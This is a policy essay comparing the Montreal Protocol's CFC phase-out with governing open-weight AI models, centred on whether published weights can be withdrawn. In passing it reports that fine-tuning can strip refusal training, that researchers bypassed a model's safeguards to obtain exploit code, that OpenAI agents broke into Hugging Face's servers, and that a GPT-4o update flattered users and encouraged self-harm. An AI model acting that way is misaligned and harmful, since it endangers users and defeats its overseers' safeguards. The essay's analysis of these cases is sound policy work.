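# Open-weight AI models and the CFC phase-out: governing a technology with no plant to close

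## The argument and the terms it needs

The Montreal Protocol is the treaty under which governments ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments signed it in 1987, and people have cited it ever since as proof that the world can agree to stop making something dangerous. Some now cite it as a model for governing artificial intelligence. Because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and a few companies train the most capable AI models, proponents argue that governments should be able to regulate the AI firms as they did the chemical firms. But some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a downloaded model keeps working whatever happens to the company that made it.

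### CFCs and the firms that made them

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. General Motors' laboratories discovered them in the 1920s, and the chemical company DuPont sold them for decades under the name Freon. CFCs beat the other early refrigerants because they were non-toxic and fairly cheap to make (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). By the 1970s their use had spread from refrigerators to car air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam, packaging and the solvents that electronics firms used for cleaning.

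In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what might happen to CFCs released into the air. The compounds are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees their chlorine, which acts as a catalyst, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. It required only cuts at first, but later amendments required a full phase-out by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

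Hammitt points out in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that very many firms used CFCs but few made them. DuPont alone had more than half of American production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1988 it still dominated a market worth $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* listed just eight producers "from around the world" that had agreed to share the toxicity testing of one substitute. The list is not the whole industry, since it omits Britain's ICI, but it gives a rough idea of how few producers had to be involved.

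Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*, describe CFC production as a relatively simple process that manufacturers could run on a small scale. They count 22 parties to the treaty with CFC plants in 1986, nine of them developing countries. Yet the larger plants in developed countries made roughly 95% of the world's supply, for commercial reasons. CFCs were a commodity that sold for about $1.50 a kilogram in the 1980s, so a producer of DuPont's size had a large advantage over smaller rivals. Transport was expensive relative to the price, so companies built their plants near the biggest markets.

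This mattered to the negotiators because most of the chemicals escaped after manufacture. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy, put the share that escaped during manufacture at under 2%. The rest escaped during use, testing and disposal, and the users were scattered everywhere and extremely hard to monitor. So the treaty limited each country's production, consumption and trade rather than regulating users.

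### What weights are

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model gets something wrong. The weights then contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

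Three activities that use the same chips differ enormously in cost, and much of the later argument depends on keeping them apart.

*Training* a leading model from scratch is the expensive step. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

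*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a small amount of new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone else can use it to undo that training.

*Inference* is running the finished model to get an answer, for example when a person asks a chatbot to plan a trip. It also needs hardware, but one user needs only a tiny fraction of what the developer needed for training.

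Developers can also use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot advance the frontier, but it lets others follow more cheaply and can work even when the stronger model's weights are secret.

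### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Developers share their models to different degrees. Google kept its Flamingo model to itself. The image generator Midjourney is available only through its maker's own application. Anthropic lets customers send requests to Claude from their own software, and OpenAI has gone further by letting customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its service. All of these are *closed* models, because the weights stay with the developer and the companies that host the model for it.

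Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight* model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Most such models are not open source, though people often call them that. In software, "open source" means that others can inspect, change and redistribute the whole program under a permissive licence. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Some also restrict how the model may be used, as Meta's licences do for Llama. A *fully open-source* model comes with its weights, training data and code, and has no restrictions on use.

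The weights matter most for governance. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, uses them as its dividing line because a person needs the weights to repurpose a model, and because a licence is hard to enforce against someone who already has the file. Its example is Meta's models, which Chinese users allegedly put to military use although the licence prohibited it.

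Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Some companies control how you deal with the helper, he said, and others give you one that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". A company that keeps the model on its own systems can monitor its use. Anthropic says that it has banned and reported accounts that misused Claude, which it could do because every request to Claude passes through a system that Anthropic oversees. A closed model therefore has two kinds of safeguards, the refusals that the developer has trained into the weights and the filters and monitoring that the developer runs around them. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine gets the trained refusals, at least at first, but not the developer's filters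 or monitoring.

There are still good reasons to publish model weights. Most researchers and small companies cannot afford to train a capable model, so they could not study or adapt one unless somebody else published it. A hospital or a law firm can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anybody. Open weights can also help with security. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on closed ones had misclassified their work as an attack. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that publication makes safeguards easier to develop.

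### The optimistic comparison

The CFC story understandably appeals to people who worry about AI. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, made a podcast episode about the Montreal Protocol's lessons for AI, with the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon as the guest.

A short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows the comparison in its simplest form. In September 2024, on the treaty's anniversary, Tom Dlal posted a note praising it. One reader objected that ozone was a poor guide to problems like AI because it had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve". The industry was concentrated, with very few plants, and substitutes were easy. Another reader replied that AI is also a concentrated industry, with a handful of companies at the frontier, all in one country, and that one could "fairly easily" pause most of them for a while. The same reader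 added that a pause might not be a good idea and might not solve the underlying safety problem.

The part about one country is out of date. The Chinese company Moonshot says that its open-weight model Kimi K3 still trails the best American models overall but beats some of the leading closed ones at certain tasks. These are the company's own claims, but even if they are somewhat exaggerated, Moonshot is a serious developer outside the United States.

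The part about concentration is stronger, and the similarity to CFCs is closer than it may seem. In both industries, the barrier to competing at the top has largely been money. Many countries could make CFCs, but few companies could make them cheaply in bulk. Similarly, the basic methods for training a model are public, but few companies can assemble the chips, data and specialists needed for a leading one. If only the number of leading firms mattered, the second forum writer would have a good case.

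### The argument against it

The case on the other side is that the number of firms at the top matters much less once capable models have been let loose. It goes like this:

1. The CFC phase-out worked because governments controlled production at a small number of sites.
2. That control worked because any new supply of CFCs had to come from a working plant.
3. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights after publication, where withdrawal means ending everyone's ability to use the model and not merely taking down a download page.
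4. Anyone who has a copy and suitable hardware can alter the model and run it without the developer.
5. Open-weight models reach worrying capabilities soon after closed models do.

*Conclusion:* the concentration of AI development in a few companies gives governments no lasting handle on the technology.

Different kinds of evidence would count against these claims. Claim (1), that governments succeeded by controlling production, is about the history of a policy, and historians can dispute it. Falkner (2005), for instance, gives the industries that used CFCs a large part in setting the pace of the phase-out, alongside the companies that produced them. Claim (2), that new supply needed a working plant, is a fact about a physical product. A leaky air conditioner has to be refilled from some supply, whereas a file of weights does not run down with use, and anyone who wants another can copy it.

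The claims that nobody can withdraw published weights (3) and that others can alter and run them (4) are about technology, and they would hold under any government or treaty. Bengio and colleagues and Özcan and colleagues both state them with little qualification. Policy has a limited effect. It can change how easily a person finds a copy, and governments have some influence over the supply of chips that count as "suitable hardware".

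The claim that open-weight models soon catch up (5) is about timing, and it is the least settled of the five. It depends on the *open-closed lag*, the time between the first closed model reaching a capability and the first open-weight model reaching it. One 2024 estimate put the lag between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. The lag depends on how fast the *frontier developers* (the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability) advance, how well others can follow, and whether those followers publish their models' weights. A company that keeps its weights private lengthens the lag, and a government that persuades it to do so might lengthen it too.

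The word "worrying" in the same premise contains an implicit judgement, since a model might give dangerous advice that is also available in any library. The usual standard is *marginal risk*, the harm a released model adds beyond what other available tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to measure in practice, and that a series of releases can create a large risk even if each adds only a little.

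The argument depends heavily on that fifth premise. The claims about withdrawal and copying concern models that are already public, while the conclusion concerns companies that will train future models, and only the claim about catching up connects the two. Controlling the frontier companies gives governments only as much time as open-weight developers need to catch up. Most governments would be delighted with ten years, but the gap may be only a few months. Even then, the whole argument is compatible with the claim of the optimist on the forum, who promised a pause only "for a little while at least".

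## How closing CFC plants worked and what it left in place

The argument's first two claims are historical. The first is that governments ended CFCs by controlling production at a few sites, and the second is that new supply could only come from a working plant. The second claim is well supported. The first is true but omits who paid for the closures and why the chemical companies came to accept them.

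### Why governments went after the producers

The world made a little over a million tonnes of CFCs in 1986, according to British industry estimates that a minister gave to Parliament (Hansard, 1987). The European Community made about 440,000 tonnes, the United States 300,000 and the rest of the world 290,000. So an agreement between the European Community and the United States alone would have covered about 70% of the supply.

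CFC plants operated in 22 countries, but only a few firms mattered. In 1987 and 1988, thirteen producers founded the industry's joint programmes for testing substitutes (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*), and membership had reached only seventeen by the mid-1990s.

The alternative was to regulate uses, and the United States had already tried that. In the late 1970s it banned CFCs in most spray cans, after consumer companies had begun to drop them anyway. Maxwell and Briscoe report that European governments rejected the American approach, so firms such as ICI went on selling CFCs for spray cans, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. Other uses also kept growing, and by the mid-1980s refrigerators, car air conditioners and foams had more than made up for the drop in CFC use in spray cans.

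A limit on total production avoids both problems. It applies whichever product the gas ends up in, and if the limit is international, a foreign rival can't simply take over the business.

The spray-can ban also made the producers easier to win over, because it left American firms with spare capacity and weak prices. Adjusted for inflation, CFC prices did not rise for more than a decade. DuPont knew of possible substitutes, but it expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were still on sale. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont backed international limits in 1986 largely because only governments could create a market for the substitutes. DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten.

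Concentrated production helped the CFC phase-out because governments had few companies to deal with. But the biggest of those companies also expected to make money from the ban. An equally concentrated industry without a more profitable substitute to sell might have kept fighting it.

### What the treaty limited

The treaty's consolidated text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), defines two quantities for each country:

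*production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used up in making other chemicals*

*consumption = production + imports − exports*

If a country made 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in a year, destroyed 2,000 and turned 8,000 into other chemicals, the treaty counted its production as 90,000 tonnes. If it also exported 30,000 tonnes and imported 5,000, its consumption was 65,000. The treaty limited both numbers. The consumption limit stopped a country from closing its own plants and importing the same amount instead, and the production limit stopped it from making unlimited amounts for export.

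Each government multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, and adds up the results. The limit applies to the total for the group of chemicals, so a producer could make more of one CFC by making less of another.

"Consumption" here does not mean use. A refrigerator filled with CFCs in 1985 that leaks in 2005 adds nothing to the 2005 figure. CFCs inside finished products fall outside the definition of a controlled substance, and recycled CFCs do not count as production. A repair business could therefore legally keep refilling old machines with old CFCs after the phase-out.

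### The schedule, and one country's allowance

For developed countries, the limits were percentages of what each had produced and consumed in 1986. The original deal froze both at that level and then required cuts of 20% and another 30%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. The American government had asked for a 95% cut by the end of the century. Governments tightened the limits at two later meetings. The London schedule, in the UN Environment Programme's *Annex I* (1990), reached zero in 2000, and the Copenhagen schedule, in its *Annex I* (1992), brought that date forward to 1996.

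As an example, the last column applies each percentage to US production of the five main CFCs in 1986, which was 311,021 weighted tonnes according to UNEP's *US Production of Group I CFCs*.

| Meeting | Limit, as a share of the 1986 level | US production limit (weighted tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989 | 311,021 |
| | 80% from July 1993 | 248,817 |
| | 50% from July 1998 | 155,511 |
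| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995 | 155,511 |
| | 15% from 1997 | 46,653 |
| | zero from 2000 | 0 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994 | 77,755 |
| | zero from 1996 | 0 |

Producers could exceed these limits by a margin, at first 10% of the 1986 level, to supply developing countries. Governments also exempted uses they agreed were essential.

American production fell faster than the limits required. It was 320,436 tonnes in 1989, slightly above the baseline but within the allowed margin. In 1990 it fell to 199,697 tonnes, more than a third below the baseline, although the treaty did not yet require any cut. American plants made 34,728 tonnes in 1995, when the limit was 77,755 tonnes, and 676 tonnes in 1996.

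Some of this must have been anticipation, since a manufacturer that expects a ban in 2000 has good reason not to design a new refrigerator around CFCs in 1990. But Falkner argues that the companies' technical progress also influenced the treaty's dates. In 1988 the industry did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine, before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. The American numbers are consistent with Falkner's argument, though they can't prove it.

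A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its obligations by ten years. Its baseline was its average annual consumption for 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. It had to freeze consumption at the baseline in 1999, cut it by half by 2005 and by 85% by 2007, and end it in 2010.

The late baseline had a weakness, because a country could raise its future allowance by expanding before 1995. The per-person ceiling did little to prevent this in large countries. China, with about 1.2 billion people, could have gone up to roughly 360,000 tonnes before reaching the ceiling, more than the United States made in 1986.

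Some CFC plants in developed countries could also stay open after 1996 to supply developing countries. UNEP's *Article 2A*, the current text of the CFC rules, reduces that allowance in steps from 2003 and ends it in 2010, so the last of these plants could legally run for up to fourteen years after the 1996 cutoff.

### A limit is not a closure

These rules required each government to "ensure" that its totals stayed under the limit, but they did not require anyone to shut a plant. A government could choose to close one factory, run five at a fifth of their capacity, or destroy some of what it made.

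The treaty even allowed some new plants. A developed country could add the output of new CFC factories to its 1986 baseline if they were under construction or contract before September 1987, already provided for in its laws, and finished by the end of 1990. The Los Angeles Times listed this among the treaty's loopholes and named the Soviet Union as the country that would benefit.

Under the treaty, one country could also transfer part of its production allowance to another, so long as their combined total stayed within the limits. A company could therefore close a small, inefficient plant in one country and make up the difference at a larger plant elsewhere, provided both governments agreed and notified the treaty's secretariat. The drafters plainly expected closures, since they mentioned "plant closures" as a reason why a country might run short, but they left the choice of plants to others.

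The limits made closure very likely. Once the permitted total reached zero, a plant without an exemption could legally make CFCs only as raw material for other chemical processes. The limits were enough to close plants in rich countries, where producers had substitutes to sell and governments could enforce the law. In poorer countries, someone usually had to pay for the plants to close.

### Countries outside the treaty

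A production limit gives companies a reason to move to countries without one. If a few countries had stayed out of the treaty, producers could have built plants there and shipped CFCs to everyone else, and the industry would have moved without shrinking.

The treaty addressed this problem by restricting trade. From January 1990, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members, and from January 1993 they had to ban exports to them as well. Also from 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption. In the example above, suppose that 20,000 of the 30,000 exported tonnes went to non-members. Before 1993, the country could subtract all 30,000 and report consumption of 65,000 tonnes. From 1993, it could subtract only the 10,000 that went to members, so its reported consumption would rise to 85,000 tonnes even if domestic use had not increased.

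Members also had to list products containing CFCs, and any member that did not formally object to the list had to ban imports of those products from non-members. They then had to consider whether to restrict goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. Finally, they promised to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members, and to give no new subsidies, loans or insurance for exporting plants that would help non-members make CFCs.

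The treaty's trade restrictions did not apply to a non-member that could show it was obeying the limits. Any other country that stayed out lost its foreign suppliers and much of its export market, while a developing country that joined got ten more years to meet the limits and help with its costs. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

These rules depended on customs officers being able to find CFCs, which travel in cylinders, and refrigerators, which are hard to hide. From 2000 the treaty required a licensing system for imports and exports of new, used and recycled CFCs, which gave officers some paperwork to check shipments against. A person can send a model's weights across a border as a file without going through customs.

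### Paying for the Chinese closures

China became the world's largest CFC producer after developed countries shut their plants in 1996, and it was a difficult place to phase out CFCs. The World Bank (2014), which ran the main phase-out project there, says Chinese consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by more than 12% a year from 1986 to 1997. The enterprises were scattered across the country, making the chemicals was increasingly profitable, and substitutes were either uncompetitive or hard to buy.

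The money came from the Multilateral Fund, which governments set up under the treaty to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. Developed countries pay into it on the scale the United Nations uses for its dues. The treaty states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" this money and on access to the new technology. A country that could not comply because the help was inadequate could say so, and the other members could not start the usual procedure against it while they considered its case.

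The first three World Bank projects in China, approved between 1993 and 1995, included payments to individual companies to stop making or using the chemicals. This was slow and expensive, and it gave nobody control over the national total, because if one factory took the money and stopped, another could take over its customers.

The fourth project, which ran from 1997 to 2013, covered ten whole sectors, including CFC production, each with its own plan. Every year, eligible companies said how much they would phase out and what it would cost, and those with the lowest cost per kilogram won contracts. The project paid them according to results. Chinese authorities also set annual quotas for the remaining producers and reduced them over time, so these producers could not expand to replace the output of closed plants.

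The Fund gave $440 million in grants for the whole project, which ended more than 100,000 tonnes of annual production of CFCs and related chemicals and converted the factories that used them. Dividing the whole sum by the production ended gives roughly $4 per kilogram of annual output, nearly three times the price of a kilogram of CFCs in the 1980s. This was still inexpensive, because the grants ended that output for every later year as well.

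The last large step came on 1 July 2007. The World Bank (2007) reported that China shut five of its six remaining CFC plants that day, two and a half years before its deadline. China had already closed 31 factories that made CFCs or halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. CFC production fell from a peak of 55,000 tonnes in 1998 to about 550 tonnes a year, all of it for asthma inhalers. In the Bank's 2014 account, all six plants closed together, but the 2007 account is more plausible because the inhalers still needed a supply of CFCs.

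China's experience complicates both sides of the argument about AI. Its government closed well over thirty CFC factories, many more than the number of companies that train the leading AI models, so controlling production can work even when production is fairly spread out. But the closures took about a decade and required a lot of money from other countries, and by then the owners had other products to make.

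Verification also mattered, because an idle machine can start again. The World Bank says that monitoring systems in each sector checked the conversions and that inspectors certified the dismantling of old equipment that *used* the chemicals. The Bank is describing its own project, so its account warrants some caution. Later events suggest that the checks missed something or that someone set up new operations afterwards.

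Russia needed a separate arrangement because the Multilateral Fund could pay only developing countries, and Russia did not count as one. A group of donor governments raised money through the World Bank to close the Russian plants, and production there ended in 2000, four years after the deadline for developed countries. As in China, the factories closed under a paid agreement, which brought production within the limit set by the treaty.

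### The CFCs already in people's refrigerators

Closing a plant does not remove the CFCs it has already sold. Some are still in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and other equipment, and they slowly leak out. Scientists call this stock the CFC bank.

The bank became more important as the uses of CFCs changed. In the 1970s most CFCs reached the air soon after manufacture, because they went into spray cans, solvents and foams that released them quickly. As those uses declined, a growing share went into equipment designed to hold the gas. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) estimates that up to 90% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced in the 1990s went into banks. Most of the remaining CFC-11 is in rigid foam, and nearly all the CFC in cooling systems is CFC-12.

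Two equations describe the process:

*bank this year = last year's bank × (1 − leak rate) + this year's production × (1 − share that escapes at once)*

*emissions this year = last year's bank × leak rate + this year's production × share that escapes at once*

Closing the plants sets production to zero, which removes the production term from each equation. The bank term remains until the bank is empty.

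The bank is hard to measure. One method is to add up everything companies have reported making and subtract everything that has reached the air. Both totals are huge, so a small error in either becomes a large error in the difference. Lickley and colleagues show that if true production of CFC-11 was 5% higher than reported, the bank in 2011 was about 50% larger than this method suggests. If production was 10% higher, the bank was twice as large. The other method is to count the equipment and estimate how fast each type leaks, which has errors of its own.

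The researchers began with ranges of plausible values for production, leak rates and immediate losses, based on sales data and equipment surveys. They then gave more weight to the combinations that best matched the CFCs measured in the air. Their estimates of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 banks were larger than those in recent international assessments, partly because companies had probably made more than they reported. The researchers' estimate of total CFC-11 production from 1955 to 2016 was about 13% above the figure in earlier assessments.

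They then estimated when chlorine levels over Antarctica would fall back below those of 1980. This would happen in 2080 if nobody touches the banks, but would have happened in 2074 if the world had destroyed every bank in 2020, or in 2067 if it had done so in 2000. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. The banks that remained in 2020 could add the equivalent of 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by the end of the century, somewhat more than the cuts the European Union had promised for 2019 to 2030.

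Lickley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could realistically have destroyed every bank, and the treaty doesn't prohibit the leaks. A technician can still draw the gas out of an old air conditioner, and a landfill operator can bury foam instead of shredding it, so that soil breaks down some of the CFCs. Each kilogram destroyed is gone for good, but finding and collecting the gas from millions of places is expensive, and the rules on production did little to help with that.

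### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 every country should have stopped producing CFCs for ordinary uses, and reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. But CFC-11 emissions rose after 2012.

Scientists could detect new CFC-11 emissions because the gas disappears from the air at a fairly steady rate. Its average lifetime is about 63 years, so the amount in the atmosphere would fall by around 1.6% a year if nobody released any more. If it falls more slowly, somebody is adding to it, and scientists can estimate how much from the difference. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed and that emissions had risen. Lickley and colleagues put the unexpected increase in emissions reported in that work at around 10,000 tonnes a year.

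Lickley and colleagues tested an obvious innocent explanation, that the CFC-11 was leaking from banks. Once they allowed for the uncertainties, their model could explain emissions up to 2012 with banks alone, but not the increase afterwards, which it could explain when they assumed new, unreported production. CFC-12 emissions, by contrast, were roughly what one would expect from old equipment.

Global atmospheric measurements could not show where the gas came from. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan were close enough to help locate the source, and in 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used their data to trace much of the increase to eastern China. By then, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had identified eight companies in four Chinese provinces that used CFC-11 to make plastic foam, mostly for insulating buildings, according to Climate Home News. The group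 estimated that as much as 70% of China's rigid foam production relied on CFC-11. It extrapolated that figure from a few companies and their contacts, so the estimate is much less secure than the finding that some companies were using the gas.

Emissions of CFC-11 fell again in 2018 and 2019, but the damage will continue because foam releases most of its gas slowly. Lickley and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of the unreported production escaped immediately, and that the rest added some 140,000 tonnes to the bank of CFC-11 still held in products such as foam. They expected the new production to delay ozone recovery over Antarctica by about one more year if it stopped in 2019.

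A later analysis suggests that the problem may have been larger. Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, conclude that CFCs probably disappear from the air faster than scientists had assumed. If so, more gas must have been entering the air to maintain the measured levels. They estimate unexpected emissions of about 23,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11 and 18,000 of CFC-12 between 2014 and 2016, so CFC-12 may have been a bigger part of the problem than earlier work suggested. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* points out that uncertainty about the size of the banks, and about how fast they leak, makes it hard to say how much illegal production there was.

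Another discrepancy involves CFC-113, which the treaty still allows companies to make as a raw material for other chemicals. In 2014 they reported making about 131,000 tonnes for this use. At the usually assumed leak rate of 0.5%, emissions would have been around 700 tonnes a year. Lickley and colleagues' 2020 study found average emissions roughly ten times as high for 2005 to 2015. Either the raw material leaks far more than people thought, or someone was making CFC-113 for other purposes.

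All this supports the claim that new supply needs a working plant. Foam makers could not meet new orders from old stocks of CFC-11, so somebody had to manufacture more, and the resulting emissions were detected in the atmosphere. It also suggests that closing the known plants had not finished the job, since closing a plant removes its capacity but not the knowledge of how to build another. CFCs are simple enough to make on a small scale, and some foam makers evidently still wanted them. Governments kept the ability to detect new production and act against the producer, who needed premises, raw materials and customers.

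### Stocks that drain and stocks that don't

The leak that makes CFC banks harmful also gets rid of them. Suppose a bank loses 4% of its contents a year and nobody adds to it. After *t* years the fraction left is 0.96 multiplied by itself *t* times, and that reaches one half when

*t = ln 2 ÷ −ln 0.96 ≈ 17 years.*

At 4% a year, a quarter of the stock is left after 34 years and an eighth after 51. The 4% is a round number for illustration. Lickley and colleagues' projections for CFC-11 imply a rate closer to 3%, which gives a half-life of about 23 years. At either rate the stock shrinks slowly and damages the ozone layer in the meantime. But governments could close the plants, leave hundreds of millions of refrigerators in place, and still expect the stock to run down.

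The leak rate for model weights is effectively zero. Disks fail and people delete files, but anyone who still has a copy can make another for the price of the storage, which is why attempts to recall published models have failed.

The training cluster, the large collection of chips on which a developer trains a model, may be AI's closest equivalent to a CFC plant, because a government that shuts down a developer can stop its next model. Closing the cluster would not affect the models already in circulation. Seventeen years after production of both had stopped, half the CFCs in the example would have leaked away, but every published model that someone had kept would still work.

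## Which models can be withdrawn after release

The argument against the CFC comparison assumes that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Two events in the summer of 2026 help test that assumption. In June the US government restricted two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and their developer, Anthropic, switched them off for everybody the same evening. In July Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. A similar order would have had some effect on K3, but much less.

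### Withdrawal and its lookalikes

Withdrawing a model ends everyone's ability to use it. People sometimes also use "withdrawal" to describe several lesser steps that developers and governments can take.

A *takedown* removes a copy of a model from one website. It does not affect copies elsewhere, including those already downloaded from that site.

*Ending support* means a company stops maintaining or hosting an old model, usually on a schedule. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, planned to keep Fable 5 until at least June 2027, with a legacy period of at least six months before retirement, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. Customers of a closed model never had a copy, so they lose access when every host retires it. If the developer of an open-weight model stops supporting it, users get no more updates but can keep using the model.

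Finally, a developer can issue a *patched version*, but this withdraws the earlier version only if the model is closed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered its users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and the faulty one was no longer available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version of gpt-oss, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep it.

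### How Anthropic switched off Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, notably classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to find and fix security flaws.

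Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it barred all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* could only infer that it probably rested on a 2018 export-control law.

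Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, although the order did not mention cutting them off. It left its other models running.

Withdrawing Fable 5 was technically easy because every request to it went to computers that belonged to Anthropic or to one of a few cloud companies. AWS offered customers two routes to the model, one through a platform that Anthropic operated and the other through Amazon's own service, Bedrock (AWS, 2026). Anthropic could close the first route itself but had to ask AWS to close the second. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported AWS's announcement that Anthropic had requested an end to access for all users in all regions.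 Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but the number of users did not make it harder to withdraw, because their own machines held only the answers they had saved.

Withdrawing a model ends its use but does not undo the effects of earlier use. A program that Fable 5 wrote on 11 June still ran on 13 June, and a competitor that had been collecting the model's outputs for distillation could keep using them.

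The order also left in place other models that could provide the same help. It came after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. One of them was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, an earlier open-weight model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. If it is right, though, withdrawing Fable 5 did not remove the ability that had worried the government, and at least one other model with that ability could not be recalled because its weights were already public.

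On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, and later on those of the cloud companies. Anthropic had added a new classifier to Fable 5 which, by its account, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Users could not decline the new classifier or keep the version from 9 June.

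### The same order applied to Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and for the first eleven days people could use it only through Moonshot's own platform. During that time Moonshot could have switched it off about as easily as Anthropic switched off Fable 5. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing open-weight models in stages, partly because a developer who sees something alarming in the early stages can still change the plan.

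The weights went up on Hugging Face on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and the files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is huge for a download but not prohibitive. On a connection of one gigabit per second, it takes

*1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds,*

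or about three and a half hours.

Suppose the US government had ordered K3's withdrawal on 28 July. Washington has little power over a company in Beijing, so to give the order its best chance, suppose also that the Chinese government had issued the same order and that every company within reach of either government had obeyed at once.

If ordered to withdraw K3, Moonshot would switch off its own service, as Anthropic did in June, and other hosts would have to do the same. Willison found seven companies already offering K3 on release day through OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to different hosts. The order would have to reach more companies than in June, and a host in a third country might ignore it, but most customers would lose access within days.

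**The official download page.** Hugging Face would delete it. This would take minutes, and anyone who followed the usual links would find nothing there.

Mirrors are copies that other people have put online. Website operators could delete the ones they recognised, but they could do little about copies shared over BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another and there is no central server to close. People could have made these copies before the order without breaking any rule, because Moonshot's licence let anyone redistribute the weights.

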